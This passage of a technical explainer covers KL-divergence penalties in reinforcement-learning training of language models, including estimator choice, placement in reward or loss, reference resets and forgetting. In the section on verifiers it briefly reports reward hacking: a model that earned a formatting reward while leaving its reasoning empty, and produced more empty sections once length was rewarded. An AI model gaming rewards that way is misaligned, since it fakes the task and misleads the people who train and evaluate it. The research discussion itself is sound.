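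Amini and colleagues saw this kind of instability in a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to write positive movie reviews. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts and applied the estimators to whole responses. k1 gave an average KL of 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for estimates from one response per prompt. k3 gave 6.28 nats, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The extreme values often came from negative reviews, which were still likely under the reference model but which the trained model rarely wrote.

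They attribute k3's low average to numerical errors in computing r, but a sample that misses the rarest responses would also lower it. When the log-ratio of a whole response is large, r is nearly zero and k3 is about one nat less than k1. The average makes up that difference only if the sample includes rare responses with a huge r. GRPO applies k3 to single tokens, where the ratios are usually much less extreme. For the same reason, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 instead of k3 for whole sequences.

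Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator, which samples responses as before but replaces each sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. In the two-option example, it would give exactly 0.116 at every token. With real models, some noise remains because the distributions depend on the tokens sampled so far. The estimator is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is at most that of k1. In the movie-review test, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of samples would.

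They also used it in RLHF, training 18 models with each estimator at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models with the best trade-off between reward and KL, 76% were trained with the new estimator, rising to 95% among those with a KL below 5 nats. Better estimates can therefore improve training as well as the accuracy of the logged KL, although this test used only a small model and a sentiment classifier.

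The method takes little extra computation but uses a lot of memory, because it needs the probabilities of the entire vocabulary at every position. To save memory, *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) computes the exact sum only for the most likely tokens and estimates the rest from a sample.

### In the reward or in the loss

PPO-style RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward, as OpenAI did in 2019. The algorithm then treats the total as a fixed number and makes responses with high totals more likely. GRPO instead adds β times k3 to the loss, the function that training minimizes, and differentiates that term directly. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), k3 helps stabilize training because it has low variance and can't be negative.

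Putting a KL estimate in the loss has a different effect from putting it in the reward. A policy update changes the KL by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy gives that response. Differentiating the estimate on responses already sampled captures only the change in the estimate itself, while putting it in the reward captures only the change in how often each response appears. An estimator with the right average value can therefore give the wrong gradient, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows this for several common implementations.

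In the two-option example, let p be the policy's probability of A, now 0.9. The true KL changes with p at a rate of

ln(0.9/0.7) − ln(0.1/0.3) = 1.35

The rate is positive, so a correct penalty pushes p down, towards the reference's 0.7. With k1 in the loss, a sampled A contributes the derivative of ln p, which is 1/0.9 = 1.11. A sampled B contributes the derivative of ln(1 − p), which is −1/0.1 = −10. Their average is

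0.9 · 1.11 − 0.1 · 10 = 0

The same happens with any policy, because its probabilities sum to one and the reference's probabilities are constants that drop out of the derivative. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise to training but doesn't, on average, move the policy towards the reference.

| Configuration | Average gradient in the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 1.35 | Correct penalty |
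| k1 in the loss | 0 | Noise only |
| k2 in the loss | 1.35 | Correct penalty |
| k3 in the loss | 2.22 | Gradient of the forward KL |
| k3 in the reward | −0.87 | Pushes the policy away from the reference |

With k3 in the loss, all of the average gradient comes from r − 1, the term added to reduce noise. Tang and Munos therefore call k3's effect as a penalty incidental. The forward KL is also zero when the two models are identical, so k3 still keeps the policy near the reference, but it leads to a different optimum. In the first section's example with responses A, B and C, the lowest-scoring response, A, has a probability of about 0.1% at the usual optimum for β = 0.25. With k3 in the loss and each response treated as a single token, its probability at the optimum is about 6%.

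With k3 in the reward, the penalty is 0.90 for B and 0.03 for A, so training makes B even rarer, although the policy already uses it less than the reference does. If k3 is in both the reward and the loss, the two gradients add up to 2.22 − 0.87 = 1.35, the correct value.

k2 works in the loss even though its average value is wrong. Differentiating ½ · (ln r)² gives the log-ratio times the gradient of ln π, which is also what k1 in the reward gives. Kezhao Liu describes the two as equivalent when the samples come from the current policy.

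In a response with many tokens, an early token affects which tokens come later, so it can lead the policy into text that the reference would rarely generate. The gradient of the sequence-level KL penalizes the early token for this later divergence, but a separate loss at each token does not. Using k2 in the loss at each token therefore gives only part of the sequence-level gradient. Tang and Munos note that the gradient of GRPO's token-level k3 isn't the gradient of the sequence-level forward KL either, because the text before each token comes from the policy instead of the reference.

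### What the configurations do in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems, using a program to check the final answers. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and always sampled from the current policy.

| Configuration | Outcome |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable, with the best test results |
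| k3 in the loss | Stable, with lower test results |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at all except 0.1 for Llama |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

Runs with k1 in the loss that stayed stable performed much like runs with no KL term, as expected, since the gradient of k1 averages to zero. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by an average of 6% on math tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions (both relative improvements). For Llama, the advantage was 16% on math and 4% on science.

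Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen with k3 in both the reward and the loss, at β = 0.1. This did better than k3 in the loss alone and was the best of all configurations on the science questions. The experiment supports their view that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator.

But comparing runs at the same β doesn't show which configuration gets more reward at a given KL. In both stable configurations, smaller β gave better results, and in a separate test on code reasoning the best run had no KL term. k3 in the loss also kept the forward KL lower, so it may have done worse partly because it held the policy closer to the reference. Tang and Munos compared reward at equal KL, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same math problems at β = 0.001. k3 in the loss and a correct gradient gave similar curves, which Tang and Munos suggest is because the policy stayed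 close enough to the reference for the forward and reverse KL to be nearly equal.

The choice of gradient mattered more when the models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL between them. A correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, while using k3 in the loss reduced it little. Gradients that also accounted for later tokens reduced the KL even faster.

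Zhang and Ba nevertheless recommend a token-level KL in the loss for reasoning models. These models produce long responses and receive reliable rewards, so Zhang and Ba see no benefit in penalizing each token for all the divergence that follows it. Their main results also rely on a new estimator and a reference model that changes during training, so they can't settle the disagreement with Shah and colleagues.

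Anyone who wants to reproduce a published β needs to know which estimator was used and where it was placed. The widely used training libraries VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL each have different settings for putting k1 in the reward. In VeRL, the k1 option is named "kl".

### Asynchronous training and DeepSeek's correction

To save time, many large systems keep generating responses while the policy is training. The policy may therefore be updated several times between generating a response and learning from it. Averages over these responses are no longer averages over the current policy, so even k1 in the reward gives a biased gradient.

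Shah and colleagues also tested all four configurations in asynchronous training, with β at 0.005. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, and Qwen2.5-7B on math at a level of 10. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with the other two configurations or with no KL term. Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward again did better on the final math and science tests. A KL penalty may therefore be more useful in asynchronous training, where it can prevent instability, than in their other experiments, where it mostly lowered performance.

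One way to correct for the older samples is to reweight them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps k3 in the loss but corrects it with the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older policy that generated it:

corrected k3 = (π / old) · (r − 1 − ln r)

Suppose the older policy in the two-option example chose A 80% of the time. Ordinary k3 would average 0.204 on tokens sampled from that policy, while the corrected version would average 0.116, the current policy's true KL.

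The correction also fixes the token-level gradient, even when the two policies are identical. The ratio is then 1, so the value of k3 doesn't change, but differentiating the ratio adds the missing term for the policy's effect on how often each token appears. In the example, the correction changes the gradient from 2.22 to the correct 1.35. Zhang and Ba build one of their estimators the same way.

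DeepSeek was particularly concerned about tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference. Ordinary k3 multiplies the gradient of ln π by 1 − r. For a token with a probability of 0.0001 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference, that multiplier is about −3,000. With the correction, it is the log-ratio, about −8, times the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. DeepSeek reports that the correction helps training converge stably.

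The correction applies to each token separately, so it doesn't account for a token's effect on later ones or for the fact that the older policy also wrote the preceding text. Correcting for the preceding text would mean multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in a response, and Shah and colleagues warn that this product becomes very noisy for long responses.

DeepSeek takes the older policy's probabilities directly from the program that generated the text, so they also reflect any mismatch between the generating and training software. It uses them to measure a separate KL, between the older and current policies, and excludes poorly scoring responses when this KL is too large.

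## Training without a fixed reference in reasoning and agent models

DeepSeek developed GRPO for math problems, where a program called a verifier can check the model's final answer against the known one. In this kind of training, the verifier replaces the learned reward model and usually gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lambert notes in a lecture that teams training reasoning models this way often dropped the KL penalty to help the models learn. By 2026, several recipes for agents, which use software tools over many turns to complete a task, had dropped it too.

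### What a verifier changes

Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimization because a verifier checks only the result and its score stops at 1, whereas a reward model's score can keep rising while quality falls. He therefore sees a smaller role for the KL penalty.

A weak verifier can still reward the wrong thing. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. A language model audited the 14,601 tasks they had generated and judged that 76% had verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 11% leaked the answer. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% on the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark when trained on the repaired tasks, compared with 59.8% when trained on the unrepaired ones. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that earned the formatting reward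 while leaving its reasoning section empty. When the team added a reward for length, some responses contained more empty sections.

The other argument for dropping the penalty is that useful reasoning may lie far from anything the reference model would normally write. To see how far, it helps to split the KL into two parts. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) does this with the chain rule, after grouping responses by their outcome:

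KL(π || ref) = KL between the outcome frequencies + average KL within each outcome

Suppose training raises the share of correct answers to a problem from 10% to 90%. The first part is then 1.76 nats. The second part covers every change in how the policy writes its correct and incorrect answers, and it can be much larger. If the policy learns a new style of reasoning that differs from the reference by 0.02 nats per token, a 10,000-token response adds 200 nats. A sequence-level penalty with β at 0.01 then subtracts 2 points, twice the reward for a correct answer.

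The first part alone is rarely an obstacle. If the reference solves a problem with probability p, a policy can solve it every time at a KL of ln(1/p), provided it keeps the relative probabilities of the correct responses unchanged. If the reference solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, this KL is 4.6 nats. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy solves that problem 99.6% of the time.

On very hard problems, the penalty can keep even the optimal policy's success rate low. If the reference succeeds once in a million attempts, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 succeeds only 2% of the time, and β has to fall below about 0.07 for it to succeed more than half the time. But a policy that starts from the reference would almost never sample a correct answer, so removing the penalty would not be enough to teach it to solve such a problem.

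### Recipes with no penalty

The paper on visual-spatial reasoning cites works that recommend removing the KL penalty to improve performance, including DAPO, a 2025 recipe by Yu and co-authors. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

Zhang and Ba, however, cite a 2025 Kimi report for an example of a large training run that still uses KL. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because a term that measures divergence from a recent version of the policy is a form of KL regularization but needs no fixed reference model.

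Ivison and colleagues also set β to zero. Lambert, a co-author, says the team measured the trade-off and found that a small KL term made collapse during training less severe but lowered the reward. He gives neither the coefficient nor how much the reward fell, so the result supports the team's choice for this recipe but doesn't show how much a penalty would lower the reward in other recipes.

Without the KL penalty, reinforcement learning raised the 9-billion-parameter model from 49.4% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite and from 20.5% to 29.6% on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. The team evaluated each run every 100 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best Lite score. This somewhat favors the Lite results, and it means that a collapse late in training would not lower the reported scores.

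Such collapses were common, often after about 300 steps. The team reduced them by sampling 32 responses to each prompt instead of 8, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, and making the simulated computers more reliable. They were surprised that the last change could let a run train smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300.

These recipes are consistent with Lambert's statement in *Regularization* that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty in 2026. RLHF normally relies on a learned reward model, and its errors are a reason to keep the policy's outputs close to the text the reward model was trained on. That reason is weaker when a good verifier provides the reward.

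Training with verifiable rewards sometimes still requires the penalty. In the visual-spatial experiments, training collapsed easily without it, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The paper suggests that the nature of the task may be the cause. Zhang and Ba likewise needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights.

It is surprising that a β as small as 0.0001 matters, since at the optimum it lets one point of reward offset 10,000 nats of KL. One possible explanation is the k3 estimator that GRPO normally puts in the loss. For a token with a probability of 0.3 under the reference but 0.0001 under the policy, k3 multiplies the gradient by about 3,000. After scaling by β, the pull back towards the reference still has a weight of 0.3, which is not negligible next to a typical reward signal of about 1. For ordinary tokens the pull is thousands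 of times weaker. If this is the mechanism, the penalty mainly prevents the policy from abandoning tokens altogether and hardly limits the overall KL.

Other runs also train well at β = 0. Lambert shows one in which the Allen Institute trained its 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model directly from the pretrained version. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated. The team could log this KL only because the software still computed the reference model's probabilities. Recipes without a reference model skip that computation, so they can't log the KL.

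### Resetting the reference

Engineers can also keep the penalty and move the reference. NVIDIA's ProRL recipe, for example, periodically replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy. The penalty drops to zero at each reset, and the policy can then move away from the new reference.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* analyzes an idealized version, in which the optimal policy of each round becomes the reference for the next and β stays the same. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After m rounds, the policy is therefore

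opt after m rounds = ref · exp(m · r/β) / Z

This is the optimum for a single round with coefficient β/m, so four rounds at β = 1 end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.25. The table applies this to the first section's example, where responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Round at β = 1 | Probabilities of A, B, C | KL from the previous round (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
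|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.006, 0.07, 0.93 | 0.06 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.001, 0.03, 0.97 | 0.02 | 1.47 |

The KL logged in the fourth round would be 0.02 nats, although the policy's KL from the original model is 1.47 nats. The values from all four rounds sum to only 0.59 nats, because KL does not add up along a path the way lengths do. To find the total, engineers have to keep the original model and measure the policy's KL from it.

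With a fixed reference, β determines where the optimal policy ends up, but when the reference is reset repeatedly, β only limits how far the policy can move in each round. The total distance then depends just as much on the number of rounds. If training continues for long enough, the policy approaches the distribution collapse that the penalty would have prevented with a fixed reference.

### A slowly moving average

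Instead of resetting the reference in jumps, Zhang and Ba let it follow the policy gradually. Their reference, which they call an anchor, is an exponential moving average of the policy's weights:

new anchor = η · old anchor + (1 − η) · policy

With η at 1 the anchor never moves, and with η at 0 each update replaces it with the current policy. They found that 0.99 worked best with their preferred KL estimator, updating the anchor every 10 training steps. After 500 steps, or 50 updates, the original weights would still make up 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of the average, so the anchor is much more like a fixed reference than a recent copy of the policy.

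Zhang and Ba also worked out how the distance between policy and anchor develops. We can follow their argument in a single direction of weight space. Suppose the reward moves the policy by a constant amount s at each step, while the penalty pulls it back by a fraction c of its current distance from the anchor. The fraction c is the product of the learning rate, β and a measure of how quickly the KL grows in that direction. If the anchor updates at every step, the distance follows the rule

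new distance = (η − c) · old distance + s

and settles at s/(1 − η + c). With a fixed anchor, η is 1 and the policy stops at a distance of s/c. With a moving anchor, the distance between the two settles, but both keep moving. The moving anchor thus limits the policy's speed instead of its total distance from the original.

For example, let c be 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the three arrangements give

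| Reference | Distance from the original model | KL from the original (no penalty = 100) | KL from the current anchor (same scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1,000s | 100 | – |
| Fixed | 100s | 1 | 1 |
| Moving, η = 0.99 | 525s | 28 | 0.25 |

The KL columns use the approximation that KL grows with the square of the distance. In the last row, the KL that the software would log is less than 1% of the KL from the original model and levels off after a few hundred steps, which could make it look as if the policy has stopped changing.

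Under the same rule, if c is larger than η, the penalty overshoots and the policy swings from one side of the anchor to the other. If c is larger than 1 + η, the swings grow at each step and training diverges. A large β can therefore destabilize training as well as slow it down.

Zhang and Ba tested the method on math with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already had some training in reasoning. The moving anchor raised the average score on six benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%. It also raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, which suggests the gain did not come from narrowing the range of solutions.

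Zhang and Ba also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. Standard GRPO averaged 31.2% on seven datasets, and adding only the moving anchor raised this to 34.8%. Combining the anchor with their more exact KL estimator raised the average to more than 42%, the paper's headline result. WARP, an earlier method that combines a moving anchor with a sequence-level penalty, reached only 10.6%. The moving anchor's contribution is therefore modest and depends on the rest of the KL term.

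### Divergence from the policy that wrote the samples

Agent recipes without a reference model still limit how far the policy can move, but they measure its distance from the sampler, the copy of the policy that generated the samples. PPO already does this by limiting the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for each token. Lambert says that in long tasks with tools, training now fails because of drift from the sampler rather than drift from the initial model.

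One reason is that the tasks are long. Ivison and colleagues allowed up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens per attempt. If the policy and the sampler differ by 0.001 nats per token, the difference adds up to 0.05 nats over a 48-token summary and 66 nats over an attempt of the maximum length. An early difference can also change which command the agent runs, and therefore everything it reads afterwards. According to Lambert, instability in the terminal experiments increased beyond 10 turns and did not occur below 5.

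Long tasks also put the sampler further behind the current policy. In asynchronous training, the policy keeps changing during a long attempt, so a single attempt may include text from several versions of the policy. Ivison and colleagues allowed the sampler to be up to four steps behind.

The mismatch between the generation and training software adds to the problem. The mismatch had frequent large spikes with Qwen 3.5. Computing the final layer at higher precision greatly reduced them. The older Qwen 3 had no such spikes even without this change, so the size of the mismatch depends on the model.

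PPO's ratio is a poor measure of this drift for rare tokens. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 has a ratio of 2, although the overall distribution has barely changed. Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which Qi and co-authors introduced in 2026, instead uses total variation, a measure based on differences between probabilities. The version in the terminal recipe groups all tokens other than the sampled one together, so the total variation is the absolute difference between the sampled token's probabilities under the two policies.

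| Probability under the sampler | Probability under the policy | Ratio | Total variation | PPO, band of 0.8 to 1.2 | DPPO, threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.001 | Outside | Inside |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 | Inside | Outside |

DPPO masks tokens outside the threshold, so they contribute nothing to the update. Ivison and colleagues found it more stable than GRPO in pilot experiments. Lambert says that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also mask tokens, using different rules for the same purpose.

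*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) ran its GRPO experiments on small models trained from scratch, so there was no earlier model to serve as a reference. The KL penalty instead measured the reverse KL from the policy that had generated the current samples, with β at 0.04. When the reward was rare and came only at the end of a task, removing the penalty made the error rise during training. According to the paper, the penalty helped because training used each batch several times, and the penalty kept the policy close to the one that had produced the batch.

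Like PPO's limit, these limits do not bound the total change, because each new batch comes from a newer sampler. A low divergence from the sampler is evidence that the samples are still a good guide for the next update, but not evidence that the policy remains close to the original model.

### Forgetting and KL from the original model

Dropping the reference could also make a model forget older skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied this by training models on a new task with either fine-tuning on sample answers or reinforcement learning. The models were a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for math, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model for picking up objects. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty.

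For each method, the team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the ones that best balanced new and old skills. They tested the language models' old skills on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on the old ones. Fine-tuning on sample answers also improved the new skill, but only with substantial losses, which were steepest for math.

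The team looked for a measurement that would predict these losses whatever the training method. The best one was the forward KL, KL(original || trained), on prompts from the new task. Engineers can therefore use it without data for every old skill they want to protect.

The often-quoted R² of 0.96 comes from a much smaller experiment, however. The team trained a three-layer network to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any digit of the right kind counted as correct, so the network could answer "2" for every even digit or spread its answers over all of them. The old skill was recognizing items of clothing. With such a small network, the team could run training to completion under many settings. Counting checkpoints saved partway through training, they had about 500 models per method for comparing possible predictors:

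| Measurement on the digit task | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(original \|\| trained) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(trained \|\| original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

In the language-model experiments, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71, a strong relation that still leaves 29% of the variation unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors of the fit average zero. That is weak support, because the errors of an ordinary least-squares fit average zero by construction. In the table, reverse KL, which RLHF software normally logs, predicted forgetting nearly as well as forward KL on the digit task.

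KL and forgetting could be correlated simply because longer training increases both. The team therefore fine-tuned the small network on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to its original answers. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. In another test, fine-tuning on the answers of a network trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the distribution the model learns rather than on the algorithm.

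The paper's appendix defines the closest labels as those that minimize the forward KL, but the forward KL is infinite for any labels that are always correct, because the original network gives wrong answers some probability. Minimizing the reverse KL does have a solution, which sets the probabilities of wrong answers to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. The paper's theorem about reinforcement learning also concerns the reverse KL. The theory therefore explains why the reverse KL stays small, but the strongest evidence on forgetting concerns the forward KL.

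### Why unpenalized training may stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning stays near the original model because it learns from the policy's own samples. In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose B and C are correct and A is wrong. The original model gives B and C probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. If training removes A and keeps the other two in proportion, the policy gives B 60% of the time and C 40%. Its reverse KL is then 0.69 nats, the lowest possible for a policy that is always correct. Fine-tuning on sample answers that are all C leads to the same accuracy but a KL of 1.61 nats. If the sample answers came from another model and were very unlikely under the original, the KL could be far higher.

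The paper proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, reinforcement learning converges to the correct policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting policy. The proof assumes that each update fits the policy almost exactly to its own correct samples, and that the set of possible policies has a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack. Real updates differ from this ideal. In the example, a basic policy-gradient step strengthens B faster than C because B is sampled more often, so the policy ends with more than 60% of its probability on B.

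To test the explanation, the team trained the Qwen model on chemistry questions with four methods. Two used the policy's own samples and two used fixed data, and one method in each pair learned from wrong answers as well as correct ones. Both methods that used the policy's own samples reached a given accuracy with less KL than the fixed-data methods, while learning from wrong answers made little difference. This contradicts the explanation given by Lai and co-authors, who found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in 2025 but attributed it to negative examples.

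Chen, Razin and co-authors (2025), whose work Lambert summarizes, reached a similar conclusion for models that learn several tasks. Reinforcement learning matched or exceeded fine-tuning on the new tasks and caused substantially less forgetting. They explain this by the direction of KL. A language model's distribution has many separate peaks, some for old skills and some for the new task. Fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL to the training data, which can draw probability away from the old peaks to cover the new data. Reinforcement learning behaves like minimizing a reverse KL, which can shift a peak for the new task and leave the others unchanged. Lambert cautions that reinforcement learning exactly minimizes a reverse KL only when the objective includes the KL penalty, so for runs with β = 0 this is an analogy.

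Other features of these runs also slow the policy's movement away from the initial model. Gao and colleagues found that PPO's limit on each update made the KL from the initial model grow much more slowly, and DPPO's threshold may have a similar effect. Ivison and colleagues used a low learning rate of one millionth. They also discarded prompts on which all 32 attempts earned the same reward, because GRPO-style training learns nothing from such a group. As the policy improves, it solves more prompts on every attempt, so fewer prompts change it. A reward model, by contrast, usually gives slightly different scores to any two answers, so training against one continues to change the policy.

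None of this guarantees a low KL. A verifier gives the same reward to two correct answers in different styles, so without a penalty nothing corrects the policy if its style drifts. The collapses at β = 0 in the terminal and visual-spatial experiments show that the natural tendency to stay close can fail. Ivison and colleagues' final model improved on math competitions, from 72.2% to 93.3%, and on fixing software bugs, from 46.2% to 55.3%. But the model could use the terminal in both tests, so these tests are closer to the new skill than to the unrelated old skills that Shenfeld and colleagues measured.

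Shenfeld and colleagues also list limits that matter for agents. They do not know why a larger KL on the new task damages old skills, and they did not test the relation on the largest models. They also did not study methods that learn from samples generated by an older version of the policy, as asynchronous agent training does.
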